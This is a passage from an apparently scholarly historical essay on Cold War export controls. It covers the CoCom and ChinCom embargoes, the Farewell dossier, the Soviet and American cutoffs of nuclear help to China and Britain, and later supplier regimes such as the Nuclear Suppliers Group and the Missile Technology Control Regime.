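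Some imports were useful even if they never spread through the economy. A military factory could run an imported machine tool or chip production line for years without anyone knowing how to build another. Soviet industrial weakness made an embargo on such equipment more effective, because a country with stronger industry would have built its own. The National Research Council thought in 1988 that the Soviet lag had grown large enough for diverted production equipment to "help the Soviets tremendously".

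The embargo probably delayed some Soviet weapons by making certain production equipment scarce but had little effect on the general level of Soviet technology. Hanson's work on the chemical industry is some of the best evidence that the Soviets absorbed Western technology poorly, yet he thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Levin and colleagues, by contrast, found no substantial evidence of a large effect. The two views differ less than they seem to if Hanson is right about a limited set of military goods and Levin and colleagues are right about the economy as a whole.

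### Farewell and the flawed designs

The Farewell documents take their name from the French codename for their source, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the technology that Soviet spies collected. When he served in Paris, a Frenchman with ties to the counter-espionage service helped him hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). In 1981 Vetrov began passing papers to the French, about 4,000 in all, and President Mitterrand told Reagan about him that July. The papers named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology collectors, and listed what they had obtained and still wanted.

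In January 1982, Gus Weiss, an economic official on Reagan's National Security Council staff, suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply the goods on the list of unfilled requests, altered so that they would look genuine but fail later. Weiss writes in *Duping the Soviets* that he thought the plan would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then have to distrust everything it had collected.

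By his account, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. According to Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004), the chips passed Soviet acceptance tests but failed intermittently in service. Western governments also used Vetrov's information to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss credits this with wrecking Line X in Europe. Soviet investigators discovered Vetrov's spying after he killed a colleague, and the state executed him.

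The expulsions are easier to confirm than the damage from the flawed goods. Weiss took part in the operation and had reason to be proud of it, and officials apparently kept no memoranda about it. Nobody has published a count of the Soviet weapons that failed or the projects that were delayed.

The most famous claim, and the most doubtful, is that CIA sabotage caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, another former member of Reagan's staff, wrote in 2004 that the CIA had planted faulty control software with the KGB. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) repeated his account, in which the software reset pumps and valves until the pressure was too high for the pipe. Weiss mentions turbines on a pipeline but no explosion, although he would have had good reason to boast of one. There was also very little time to write the software, get it to the KGB and have Soviet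 engineers install it, because Weiss proposed the operation only in January 1982 and the first shipments took a few months to arrange. A former KGB chief in the region has denied the story. Some sabotage of pipeline equipment may well have happened, but there is no good evidence for the explosion.

Flawed military goods also carry a risk that Weiss does not discuss. A chip that fails at random in a system that warns of nuclear attack could endanger both sides, whereas in a tank it would harm only the tank's owner. There is no evidence that any flawed chips got into such a system, but it is unclear how the Americans could have made sure that none did.

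### Did falling behind make the Soviet Union less dangerous?

A country that knows its weapons are inferior may become more cautious. The most striking evidence is a private conversation in 1983 between Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and Leslie Gelb, a former American official. As Gelb recalled nine years later, Ogarkov said the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two". He said modern military power depended on computers, which the Soviet authorities could not let spread through society. He thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

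A general who believed this had little reason to want a war with NATO. But he also had a strong motive to seek more money, and his remarks do not show that the leadership was acting more cautiously. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when it was already far behind in computing. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. This suggests that Soviet leaders were growing more frightened, which would have made them more likely to misread a crisis.

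The Soviet Union relied on larger numbers and may also have used them, along with nuclear weapons, to make up for poor electronics, but its reliance on numbers dated back to the Second World War, long before there was a computer gap. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced the simplicity of Soviet weapons to labour-intensive factories and soldiers with little technical training. By the 1980s Soviet designers were turning to more complex weapons, partly because they compared their work with the West's. Meanwhile the Americans used their lead to build accurate cruise missiles, unmanned surveillance aircraft and guided bombs that could offset Soviet numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

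The evidence is mixed on whether conventional weakness made the Soviet Union rely more on nuclear weapons. Its arsenal kept growing into the mid-1980s, which fits the theory. But in 1982 the Soviet government promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which would be odd for a country relying on them to make up for a weak army, though many in NATO did not believe the promise. Russia withdrew it in 1993, after its conventional forces had decayed. That is better evidence for the theory, but export controls had little to do with the decay.

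The most hopeful view is that technological pressure pushed the Soviet Union to negotiate. Leese argues that Reagan's combination of the computer embargo, displays of advanced weapons and diplomacy worked. Weiss writes that by 1987 the Politburo had concluded that the country could no longer compete. That December, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

The timing only partly supports this view. The Soviet Union signed its first strategic arms agreement with the United States in 1972, when it had roughly caught up in nuclear forces and the West was relaxing its export controls. In November 1983, when the controls were tight and the Soviet Union was far behind in computers, its negotiators walked out of the missile talks. It was still far behind when Gorbachev signed a missile treaty in 1987, so the computer gap alone cannot explain why he agreed to what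 his predecessors had rejected. He was a different kind of leader, and a fall in oil prices in 1986 had cut Soviet export earnings.

Before Gorbachev, outside pressure seems, if anything, to have kept Soviet military spending up. In 1983, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet leadership to stay committed to weapons research even if the civilian economy got worse. Weiss himself recalls that the Soviet military asked for a bigger budget after Reagan's "evil empire" speech that year. The technology gap probably strengthened the case for reform once a leader was willing to hear it, but most of the gap had domestic causes, so CoCom deserves only a small share of the credit.

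### The harsher embargo on China

In September 1952, during the Korean War, the CoCom governments set up a China Committee, known as ChinCom. Its embargo covered some two hundred items that members could sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. Officials called this the "China differential". The differential made little practical sense after the war, especially once CoCom shortened the Soviet list in 1954, because the Soviet Union could buy many of the goods and send them to China by rail.

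Britain had recognised the communist government in Beijing in 1950 and wanted to trade with China, especially for Hong Kong's sake. It argued for years that the differential hurt Western exporters more than China. In May 1957 it announced that it would apply the same list to China as to the Soviet Union, and most other members soon did the same. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

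Some American officials hoped the harsher embargo would strain China's alliance with the Soviet Union as well as slow Chinese industry. In December 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the British and French that keeping China under pressure was the best way to strain the alliance, because China would then ask the Soviets for more than they could give. Critics thought trade with the West would do more to draw China away from Moscow.

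The historian Shu Guang Zhang, in *Economic Cold War* (2001), argues that the embargo first pushed China and the Soviet Union closer together and then added to the strain between them. China had to turn to the Soviet bloc for machinery, and by the mid-1950s most of its foreign trade was with communist countries. Chinese leaders resented depending on Soviet prices, loans and advisers, while Soviet leaders had to supply factories and engineers to a much poorer and more populous country.

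Dependence was only one cause of the split, and probably not the main one. Mao objected to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 attack on Stalin and to his policy of peaceful coexistence with the West, and the two governments clashed over Taiwan and India. *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), by the historian Lorenz Lüthi, gives most weight to ideology. The worst quarrels also came after 1957, when China could buy more from Western Europe and Japan.

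Even if Dulles was right, the split had mixed effects on the world's safety. The West no longer faced a united communist bloc, but Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. China had finished its bomb on its own after Moscow stopped helping in 1959.

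## What happened when Britain and China lost an ally's nuclear help?

The United States cut off nuclear help to Britain in 1946, years before the Soviet Union did the same to China. Both allies went on to test a bomb, Britain a little over six years after its cutoff and China a little over five. Britain and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958 and have continued it ever since, but China and the Soviet Union came close to war in 1969.

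### Britain after the McMahon Act

Early in the Second World War, British scientists led research on the atomic bomb. In 1941 a government committee code-named MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the American government to build one. In wartime Britain could not afford the enormous factories a bomb required, so in August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' work in North America. About two dozen scientists from the British programme went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. They included William Penney, who later ran Britain's own bomb project, and Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who was spying for the Soviet Union.

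In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret note promising that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. Few Americans knew about the note, and after Roosevelt died, officials in Washington could not find their copy. Congress was unaware of the wartime agreements when it debated atomic energy in 1946, but members knew that police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, that March for passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, barred the government from sharing information about bombs or bomb material with any foreign country, including Britain.

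British ministers felt cheated. At a cabinet committee meeting in October 1946, two economic ministers wanted to drop plans for an expensive uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had just had an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart. An official later recalled him insisting, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs." In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five colleagues secretly decided to build a bomb.

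The British government approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before the McMahon Act, so the act did not give Britain the idea of building a bomb. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, argues in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that ministers acted on the assumption that a great power must have every major new weapon, rather than in response to an immediate military threat. The act mainly prevented Britain from sharing the work with the United States, which would have been cheaper.

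Penney's group understood how the American bomb worked, but British scientists had seen little of the American plutonium factories, so British engineers had to design their own reactors, which they built at Windscale in north-west England. On 3 October 1952 Penney's team exploded a plutonium bomb inside an old frigate off Western Australia. Britain would almost certainly have had a bomb earlier with American help, but nobody can say how much earlier, because money and materials were also short.

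The two governments bargained throughout these years. In January 1948 Britain gave up its wartime right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and let the Americans have most of the available uranium ore, in return for limited technical information. In 1949 American negotiators suggested that most production take place in North America and that Britain receive some of the finished bombs. Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended those talks.

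A month after the British test, the United States tested its first hydrogen device, and Britain was behind again. The cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954. The first attempt, in May 1957, released much less energy than its designers wanted, but a test that November reached 1.8 megatons. The hurry was expensive and sometimes dangerous. In October 1957 a Windscale reactor caught fire, partly because of the pressure to produce material for the new bomb, and spread radioactivity across the countryside.

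That same month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans worried that they were losing the technological race, and Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. The 1958 amendment let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified. The two countries signed an agreement in July 1958, and Britain soon began making versions of American warheads.

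Sputnik and the wish to repair relations between Britain and the United States after their quarrel over the 1956 Suez invasion did at least as much to restore American help as Britain's proof that it could manage without it. The amendment suggests that this proof mattered, but Eisenhower made his promise about two weeks before the successful November test. Britain also gave up some of its new independence in 1962, when it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines. It has relied on American submarine missiles ever since.

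### What the Soviet Union promised China

Mao Zedong wanted a bomb before the Soviet Union had offered any help with one. American leaders had threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and again in the 1954–55 crisis over islands near Taiwan. In October 1954 Mao told Khrushchev he was interested in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was surprised and advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor. Mao approved a weapons programme the following January, and for the next two years he used Soviet help with civilian nuclear energy to prepare for it.

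Khrushchev refused China nuclear help in 1954 but agreed to it in 1957. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that he was repaying a political debt. In June 1957 he had survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao quickly supported him. Their evidence is mainly the timing. China had been asking for help with missiles since 1956 and had received little more than training and two sample rockets. When it asked again in July 1957, Soviet officials agreed within weeks. The historian Victor Gobarev's older account stresses Khrushchev's belief in world revolution, but that does not explain why he changed his mind.

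China and the Soviet Union signed their accord on 15 October 1957. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, and the uranium gas needed to start it. It also promised sample missiles and help in designing a test site. A second agreement, in September 1958, set completion dates of 1959 or 1960 for individual projects.

Much of this help arrived. In December 1957 two trains brought R-2 missiles, an improved version of the German V-2. A group of 103 specialists came to teach Chinese soldiers to use them. Soviet forces had already retired the R-2, but Qian Xuesen, the engineer who led China's missile research, told the soldiers that it would save them from detours. In September 1958 China formally took over a Soviet-designed research reactor near Beijing, along with a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Chinese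 physicists trained at Dubna, an international institute outside Moscow. Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the nuclear programme range from 640 to more than 1,000.

The Soviets limited their help even in the best year. When Soviet weapons designers went to China in 1958 to explain the bomb, their superiors let them discuss only a design from 1951. A missile general sent to China the next year had orders to teach only about equipment already delivered. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy their third-rate or outdated equipment.

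### How the help ended

In August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island near the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Mao had not consulted Khrushchev, although the Soviet Union had a treaty obligation to defend China and the United States was protecting Taiwan. Khrushchev concluded that his ally might drag him into a war.

A quarrel over an American missile made relations worse. During the crisis, Taiwanese pilots fired new Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, and one landed in China without exploding. Soviet officials asked to examine it. The Chinese ignored the request, then said they were still studying the missile, and handed it over months later without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev retaliated by withholding information on a longer-range Soviet missile.

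He also began to delay sending the model bomb. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. According to one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while everyone waited for an order to send it.

The refusal finally came in a letter of 20 June 1959, available in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). Soviet leaders presented the refusal as only a postponement. They explained that they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, who might abandon the talks if they learned about the bomb. They added that China would need at least two more years to produce bomb material and had no use for the design before then. They promised to keep helping China build its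 nuclear industry and to defend it with Soviet nuclear weapons if war broke out.

But Khrushchev and Mao's government quarrelled bitterly in October 1959, and Soviet officials began to delay or refuse almost every nuclear request. In the summer of 1960 they called the specialists home. Five who were supervising equipment installation at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left on 8 July, and the last nuclear specialists had gone by 23 August. They took important blueprints, though some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues. The Chinese later named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

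### How much did China do alone?

Chinese histories have focused on what the country achieved after 1959. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) also calls the project "mostly independent", but acknowledges that it benefited greatly from Soviet support. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012) dates China's decision to seek self-sufficiency to May 1958, when Soviet help was still plentiful. Shen and Xia, by contrast, think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. They see the withdrawal as a serious setback that came too late to stop the programme.

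These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a country can want self-sufficiency without having it. The table separates what China had received from what it still had to do. It draws on Shen and Xia and on the declassified American records in Burr and Richelson (2000), *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

| Part of the programme | Soviet contribution by August 1960 | Work left to China |
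|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Reactor, cyclotron, places at Dubna, teachers | More advanced research |
| Uranium supply | Geologists, mining equipment | Making the uranium gas for enrichment |
| Enrichment | Help with the Lanzhou plant and some of its equipment | Finishing the plant and mastering the technology |
| Plutonium | Plans for a production complex | All the key components |
| Bomb design | Lectures on a 1951 design | A working design, without the model or blueprints |
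| Missiles | Short-range R-2 missiles and training | Longer-range missiles |

The Soviet Union had promised help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960 nine were complete, and another nine had to close because they lacked Soviet equipment or materials. The Chinese also shut down their unfinished plutonium plant, which produced no weapons-grade plutonium until 1968. They used enriched uranium for their first bomb instead.

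The Soviet letter allows a rough estimate of the delay. In June 1959, Soviet experts thought China was at least two years from producing bomb material, so mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first suitable uranium in January 1964, about two and a half years after that. But the withdrawal cannot have caused all the delay. The Soviet estimate was a minimum, and complicated factories often open late. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise and collectivise the economy, also led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The museum's history describes bomb research slowing drastically, and by 1961 some officials wondered whether China should continue the project at all.

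China named its bomb project after June 1959, when the Soviet Union refused to provide a model bomb, but the refusal probably mattered much less than the recall of Soviet engineers in 1960. Chinese scientists tested their bomb mechanism without its uranium core in November 1963, before Lanzhou had produced any uranium to put in it. A Soviet blueprint might have saved them a great deal of work, but it could not have given them a bomb much sooner.

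The withdrawal also had some benefits for China. In *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)* (1960), written in July as the specialists were leaving, Nie called the Soviet "stranglehold" on key technology infuriating but thought it might push China to develop its own. He admitted that Soviet designs and equipment had helped China learn quickly, but thought they had also encouraged a habit of "blindly holding out our hands". Self-reliance, he argued, might take more money and time but would train people. Nie was trying to make the best of a bad situation, so his optimism doesn't prove that the pressure worked. His report is better evidence that the Soviet contribution was large, because he was arguing for independence and had no reason to exaggerate Soviet help.

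After the cutoff, Zhou Enlai, the premier, set a target of building an atomic bomb within eight years. China tested one after just over five, on 16 October 1964. It tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, on 17 June 1967. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union almost four. China had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but its speed still suggests that its scientists no longer needed Soviet help.

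The museum offers another explanation. It reports that Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain released from prison in 1959, spent that summer in East Germany going over bomb designs with the Chinese physicist Qian Sanqiang. The claim also appears in a book co-written by Thomas Reed, who popularised the doubtful story of the Siberian pipeline explosion. Even if the meetings took place, Fuchs could not have told the Chinese how to build a hydrogen bomb, because he had been out of weapons work for nine years and knew only early ideas for one.

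### The effect on danger

The Soviet Union lost influence over China when it withdrew its nuclear help. In December 1957, two months after the nuclear accord, China publicly backed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests. In October 1960, less than two months after the last specialists left, its foreign ministry told Chinese embassies that China could not agree to Khrushchev's latest disarmament plan. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* treats China's earlier support as given in exchange for technical help. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet embassy secretary at the time, later called Moscow's refusal to supply the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage.

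The dispute became fully public in the summer of 1963. On 14 July the Soviet party published a statement arguing that "the atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle" (quoted in Clemens, *Moscow and Arms Control*, 1965). In August the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, but China never signed it. Ten days after the signing, a Chinese spokesman accused Khrushchev of refusing China a sample bomb in June 1959, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online press archive.

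The split also made an American attack on China's nuclear sites easier to imagine. While Soviet engineers worked there, an attack would have risked killing them and starting a war with their government. By 1963 they had gone, and Kennedy hoped Khrushchev might even help. William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, recalled the president wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. Foster once mentioned an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

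Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was about acting against China's nuclear programme. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions as talk. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, doubts that Kennedy had a definite plan. But Burr and Richelson show that officials did much more than talk. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda to a blockade, air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon, although their acting chairman thought that overt force was unrealistic. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained".

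That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly so far inland without being shot down. In December, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the best analysis of these ideas in April 1964. He estimated that an attack would gain perhaps four or five years. The Chinese would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also thought that China would be a cautious nuclear power, because it would remain far weaker than the United States. He concluded that the threat did not justify the risks of attacking, though he did not rule out covert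 action if China committed open aggression. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than attack without provocation.

American intelligence was also poor enough that a raid might have failed. Analysts thought China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel-component plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. Lanzhou, which analysts considered unfinished, was already producing the uranium for the bomb. Commandos who destroyed Baotou could have started a war and still left China with enough uranium for its test.

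The Soviet Union had refused to join an American attack on China, but it later threatened to attack China itself. In September 1964, Khrushchev responded to Mao's comments about the border by warning that the Soviet Union would defend its frontiers with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Burr and Richelson call this the first Soviet nuclear threat against China. In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. A Soviet journalist with KGB connections also wrote publicly about such an attack. These may have been bluffs to force China into border talks, which began in October, but Chinese leaders took them seriously enough to leave Beijing that month.

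China's small arsenal probably helped to deter an attack, but it also gave Soviet leaders a reason to consider attacking. Such a crisis would have been much less likely if the alliance had held, and it is hard to see how withholding the model bomb made the Soviet Union safer. The strongest argument in Khrushchev's favour is that giving China the model could have wrecked the test ban talks. The 1963 treaty did end atmospheric testing by three countries, though it came two years later than anticipated in the letter.

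China stayed outside most nuclear rules for decades. It passed a bomb design to Pakistan, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, in 2004. The Soviet refusal gave China a grievance against rules written by the existing nuclear powers, but that grievance does not explain all of the delay. Like China, France rejected the test ban and waited until 1992 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any country still developing its arsenal had good reason to avoid such commitments.

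China's behaviour as a nuclear power was less alarming than Kennedy had feared. On the day of its first test it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. Robert Johnson's forecast was largely right, at least about military caution.

### Did the refusal cause the split?

The Soviet and Chinese governments had been quarrelling over ideology since 1956. In the summer of 1958 Mao was furious about Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a jointly run radio station, which he saw as attempts to control China. China then shelled Jinmen, and the two governments argued over the Sidewinder missile. Shen and Xia therefore argue convincingly that Khrushchev withheld the bomb in response to a relationship that was already going wrong.

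He apparently meant it as a warning. In February 1959, after the Sidewinder quarrel, the Soviet Union agreed to sell China naval vessels and missiles and let it manufacture Soviet equipment. That September, three months after the letter, Khrushchev approved sending six more defence specialists. A Soviet report from the same month, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, still called the Chinese "friends".

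But the refusal did damage, because it confirmed Mao's suspicion that the Soviet Union wanted China to remain dependent, and in 1963 he made it into an effective public accusation. The 1960 recall did more damage because it affected civilian factories across the country as well as the bomb program. Delivering the model might have postponed the rupture, but the two governments would still have disagreed on other matters, including how much risk to take with the United States.

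### Why one alliance recovered

American lawmakers did not pass the McMahon Act to punish Britain, and many did not know that it broke a promise to the British. The two governments kept sharing intelligence and planning for war together, and in 1949 they helped found NATO. Both saw the Soviet Union as the main threat, so a British bomb could add to the forces facing it. Khrushchev, by contrast, withheld his model bomb from China because he distrusted what Mao might do, and a Chinese bomb made that fear more serious.

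The two junior partners also wanted different things. British leaders built a bomb partly because they hoped to become a partner worth helping, and they accepted American missiles once the United States offered them. Mao wanted a weapon that no other government could control. He had already refused a joint fleet, and he probably would not have accepted Soviet help on the terms Britain took from the United States.

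The Soviet Union had a chance to try again in October 1964, when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power two days before the Chinese test. Zhou Enlai travelled to Moscow in November to see whether the new leaders would change course. At a reception, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, suggested to members of the Chinese delegation that they get rid of Mao, as the Soviets had got rid of Khrushchev. Leonid Brezhnev, the new party leader, said Malinovsky had been drunk and apologised, but Zhou went home without an agreement.

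## Have controls on suppliers kept states from nuclear weapons and missiles?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. No international inspectors monitored the reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to the sale before there was an agency to send them. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that US safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

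### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, exporters could sell nuclear equipment to states without the bomb only under safeguards, which are inspections and audits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty did little to discourage sales of the most sensitive plants, which enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. A committee of exporters had listed goods that required safeguards, but it took its authority from the treaty, which France had refused to sign. Other exporters had little reason to turn down sales that French firms could then make.

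Kissinger preferred a small, discreet meeting to a large conference. He brought together the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union, which disliked the spread of nuclear weapons as much as the Americans did. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and came in only after Kissinger promised that the group would act by consensus. The seven governments finished their guidelines in November 1975. By the time the IAEA published them in 1978, fifteen governments had accepted them.

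The guidelines have a "trigger list" of goods made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Before a member approves their export to a state without nuclear weapons, the buyer must promise not to use them to make explosives. It must also promise to guard them, accept IAEA safeguards on them and ask before passing them on. These conditions apply to buyers inside and outside the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. For enrichment and reprocessing plants, the guidelines ask sellers to exercise "restraint", which each government can interpret for itself. George Vest, a senior State Department official, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons on its own.

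Members argued most about how much of a buyer's nuclear industry the inspectors should see. Under the 1975 rules, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection, then use what its engineers had learned to build an uninspected one next to it. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear sites. France would not demand these of buyers because it objected to the treaty itself. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) shows from British archives that this dispute was largely why the group stopped meeting. President Carter was also more interested in stopping reprocessing, and he moved that question to a long international study. The group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991.

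The members met again about a week after the Gulf War ended, worried about how much nuclear equipment Iraq and Pakistan had secretly bought abroad. Inspectors entered Iraq that May and found a much larger weapons programme than Western governments had suspected, which made it easier to agree on tougher rules. France joined the treaty in 1992, and that year the group finally required full-scope safeguards and added a second list, of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Inspectors cannot track every machine tool, so the exporting government has to judge whether the buyer is likely to use it for a weapon or in an uninspected nuclear plant. Members tell one another which sales they have refused, which makes it harder for a buyer to take the same order to another country.

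The group changes its lists by consensus, and each government then writes the changes into its own law, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). Its technical experts also discuss removing goods that have become too common to control, a step CoCom found difficult. But the group is voluntary, and its members can make exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the full-scope rule. India can now import reactors and uranium while keeping inspectors out of its weapons plants. The exemption was odd for a group that began as a response to India's test. Pakistan has asked for the same treatment.

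### Missile controls and the Condor II

The United States and six allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987. It is voluntary too, and it divides goods into two categories. Category I covers complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. It also covers their major parts, such as rocket stages and guidance systems. Members should almost always refuse to sell these, and should never sell a factory to make them. Category II covers materials and parts that also have other uses, which members consider case by case. Satellite launchers use much the same technology as long-range missiles, so the regime restricts them as well. This later led to a quarrel over a rocket engine that India wanted from Russia.

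The Condor II missile was one of the regime's first targets. Argentina's air force had begun the project after losing the Falklands War in 1982, and Egypt and Iraq joined as partners. They wanted a missile that could carry about half a tonne some 1,000 kilometres. Iraq provided much of the money, and a network of European companies provided most of the expertise. The project was unusually easy to obstruct because these companies' governments belonged to the new regime and could stop their exports. In 1988 American agents also broke up a scheme to smuggle missile materials from the United States to Egypt. Egypt soon withdrew.

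Argentina might have kept developing the missile slowly without its partners. But Carlos Menem, who became president in 1989 during a severe economic crisis, wanted American help with the country's debts and needed foreign investment. His government cancelled the Condor in 1991, despite the air force's objections, and joined the missile regime in 1993. The export controls had made the missile slow and expensive to build, and Menem's need for American goodwill gave him a reason to abandon it.

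Iraq lost the Condor but had other missiles. It had bought Soviet Scuds before the regime existed, and its engineers had already extended their range. In 1991 it fired dozens of them at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Condor would have carried a heavier load farther, so stopping it probably made the region safer. The regime had much less effect on the spread of older Scud technology. North Korea, which never joined, copied the Scud and sold the missiles to Iran and Syria.

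### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung Hee began to doubt that the Americans would defend his country and started secret work on nuclear weapons. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and sought a reactor from Canada. After India's nuclear test, American officials looked more closely at both deals. They pressed France and Canada to hold back, and told South Korea that an American loan for a power reactor and the wider relationship were at risk. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976.

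Taiwan's leaders wanted a bomb after China tested one in 1964. They bought a Canadian research reactor similar to India's and looked for reprocessing equipment in Europe, where American diplomats persuaded suppliers not to sell it. Taiwan then worked on reprocessing by itself. In 1976 the United States demanded that it stop, and Taiwan promised it would. It could hardly refuse, because it relied on American weapons for its defence and on American fuel for its nuclear power stations.

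Neither case was completely settled. Taiwan resumed some secret work in the 1980s, until a nuclear engineer who was informing the CIA defected in January 1988 and the United States forced Taiwan to close its research reactor. Close relations with Taiwan gave the United States a way to discover the work as well as stop it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had carried out small undeclared experiments with plutonium and enriched uranium.

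European suppliers' refusals probably mattered less than the American threats. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) studied several American allies and concluded that economic or technological reliance on the United States does more than anything else to halt an ally's weapons programme once it has begun. He thinks analysts have generally exaggerated how much American coercion achieved. Threatening an ally can also be counterproductive. Park started his programme because he feared that the Americans would leave, and they persuaded him to stop partly by hinting that they might leave.

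### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. It ordered a reprocessing plant from France, and in 1976 Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it would give up the deal. France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel. By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb, which was to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, had given Pakistan Urenco's centrifuge designs in 1974 and returned home the following year. The cancellation left Pakistan relying on centrifuges but, contrary to some accounts, did not cause it to turn to them.

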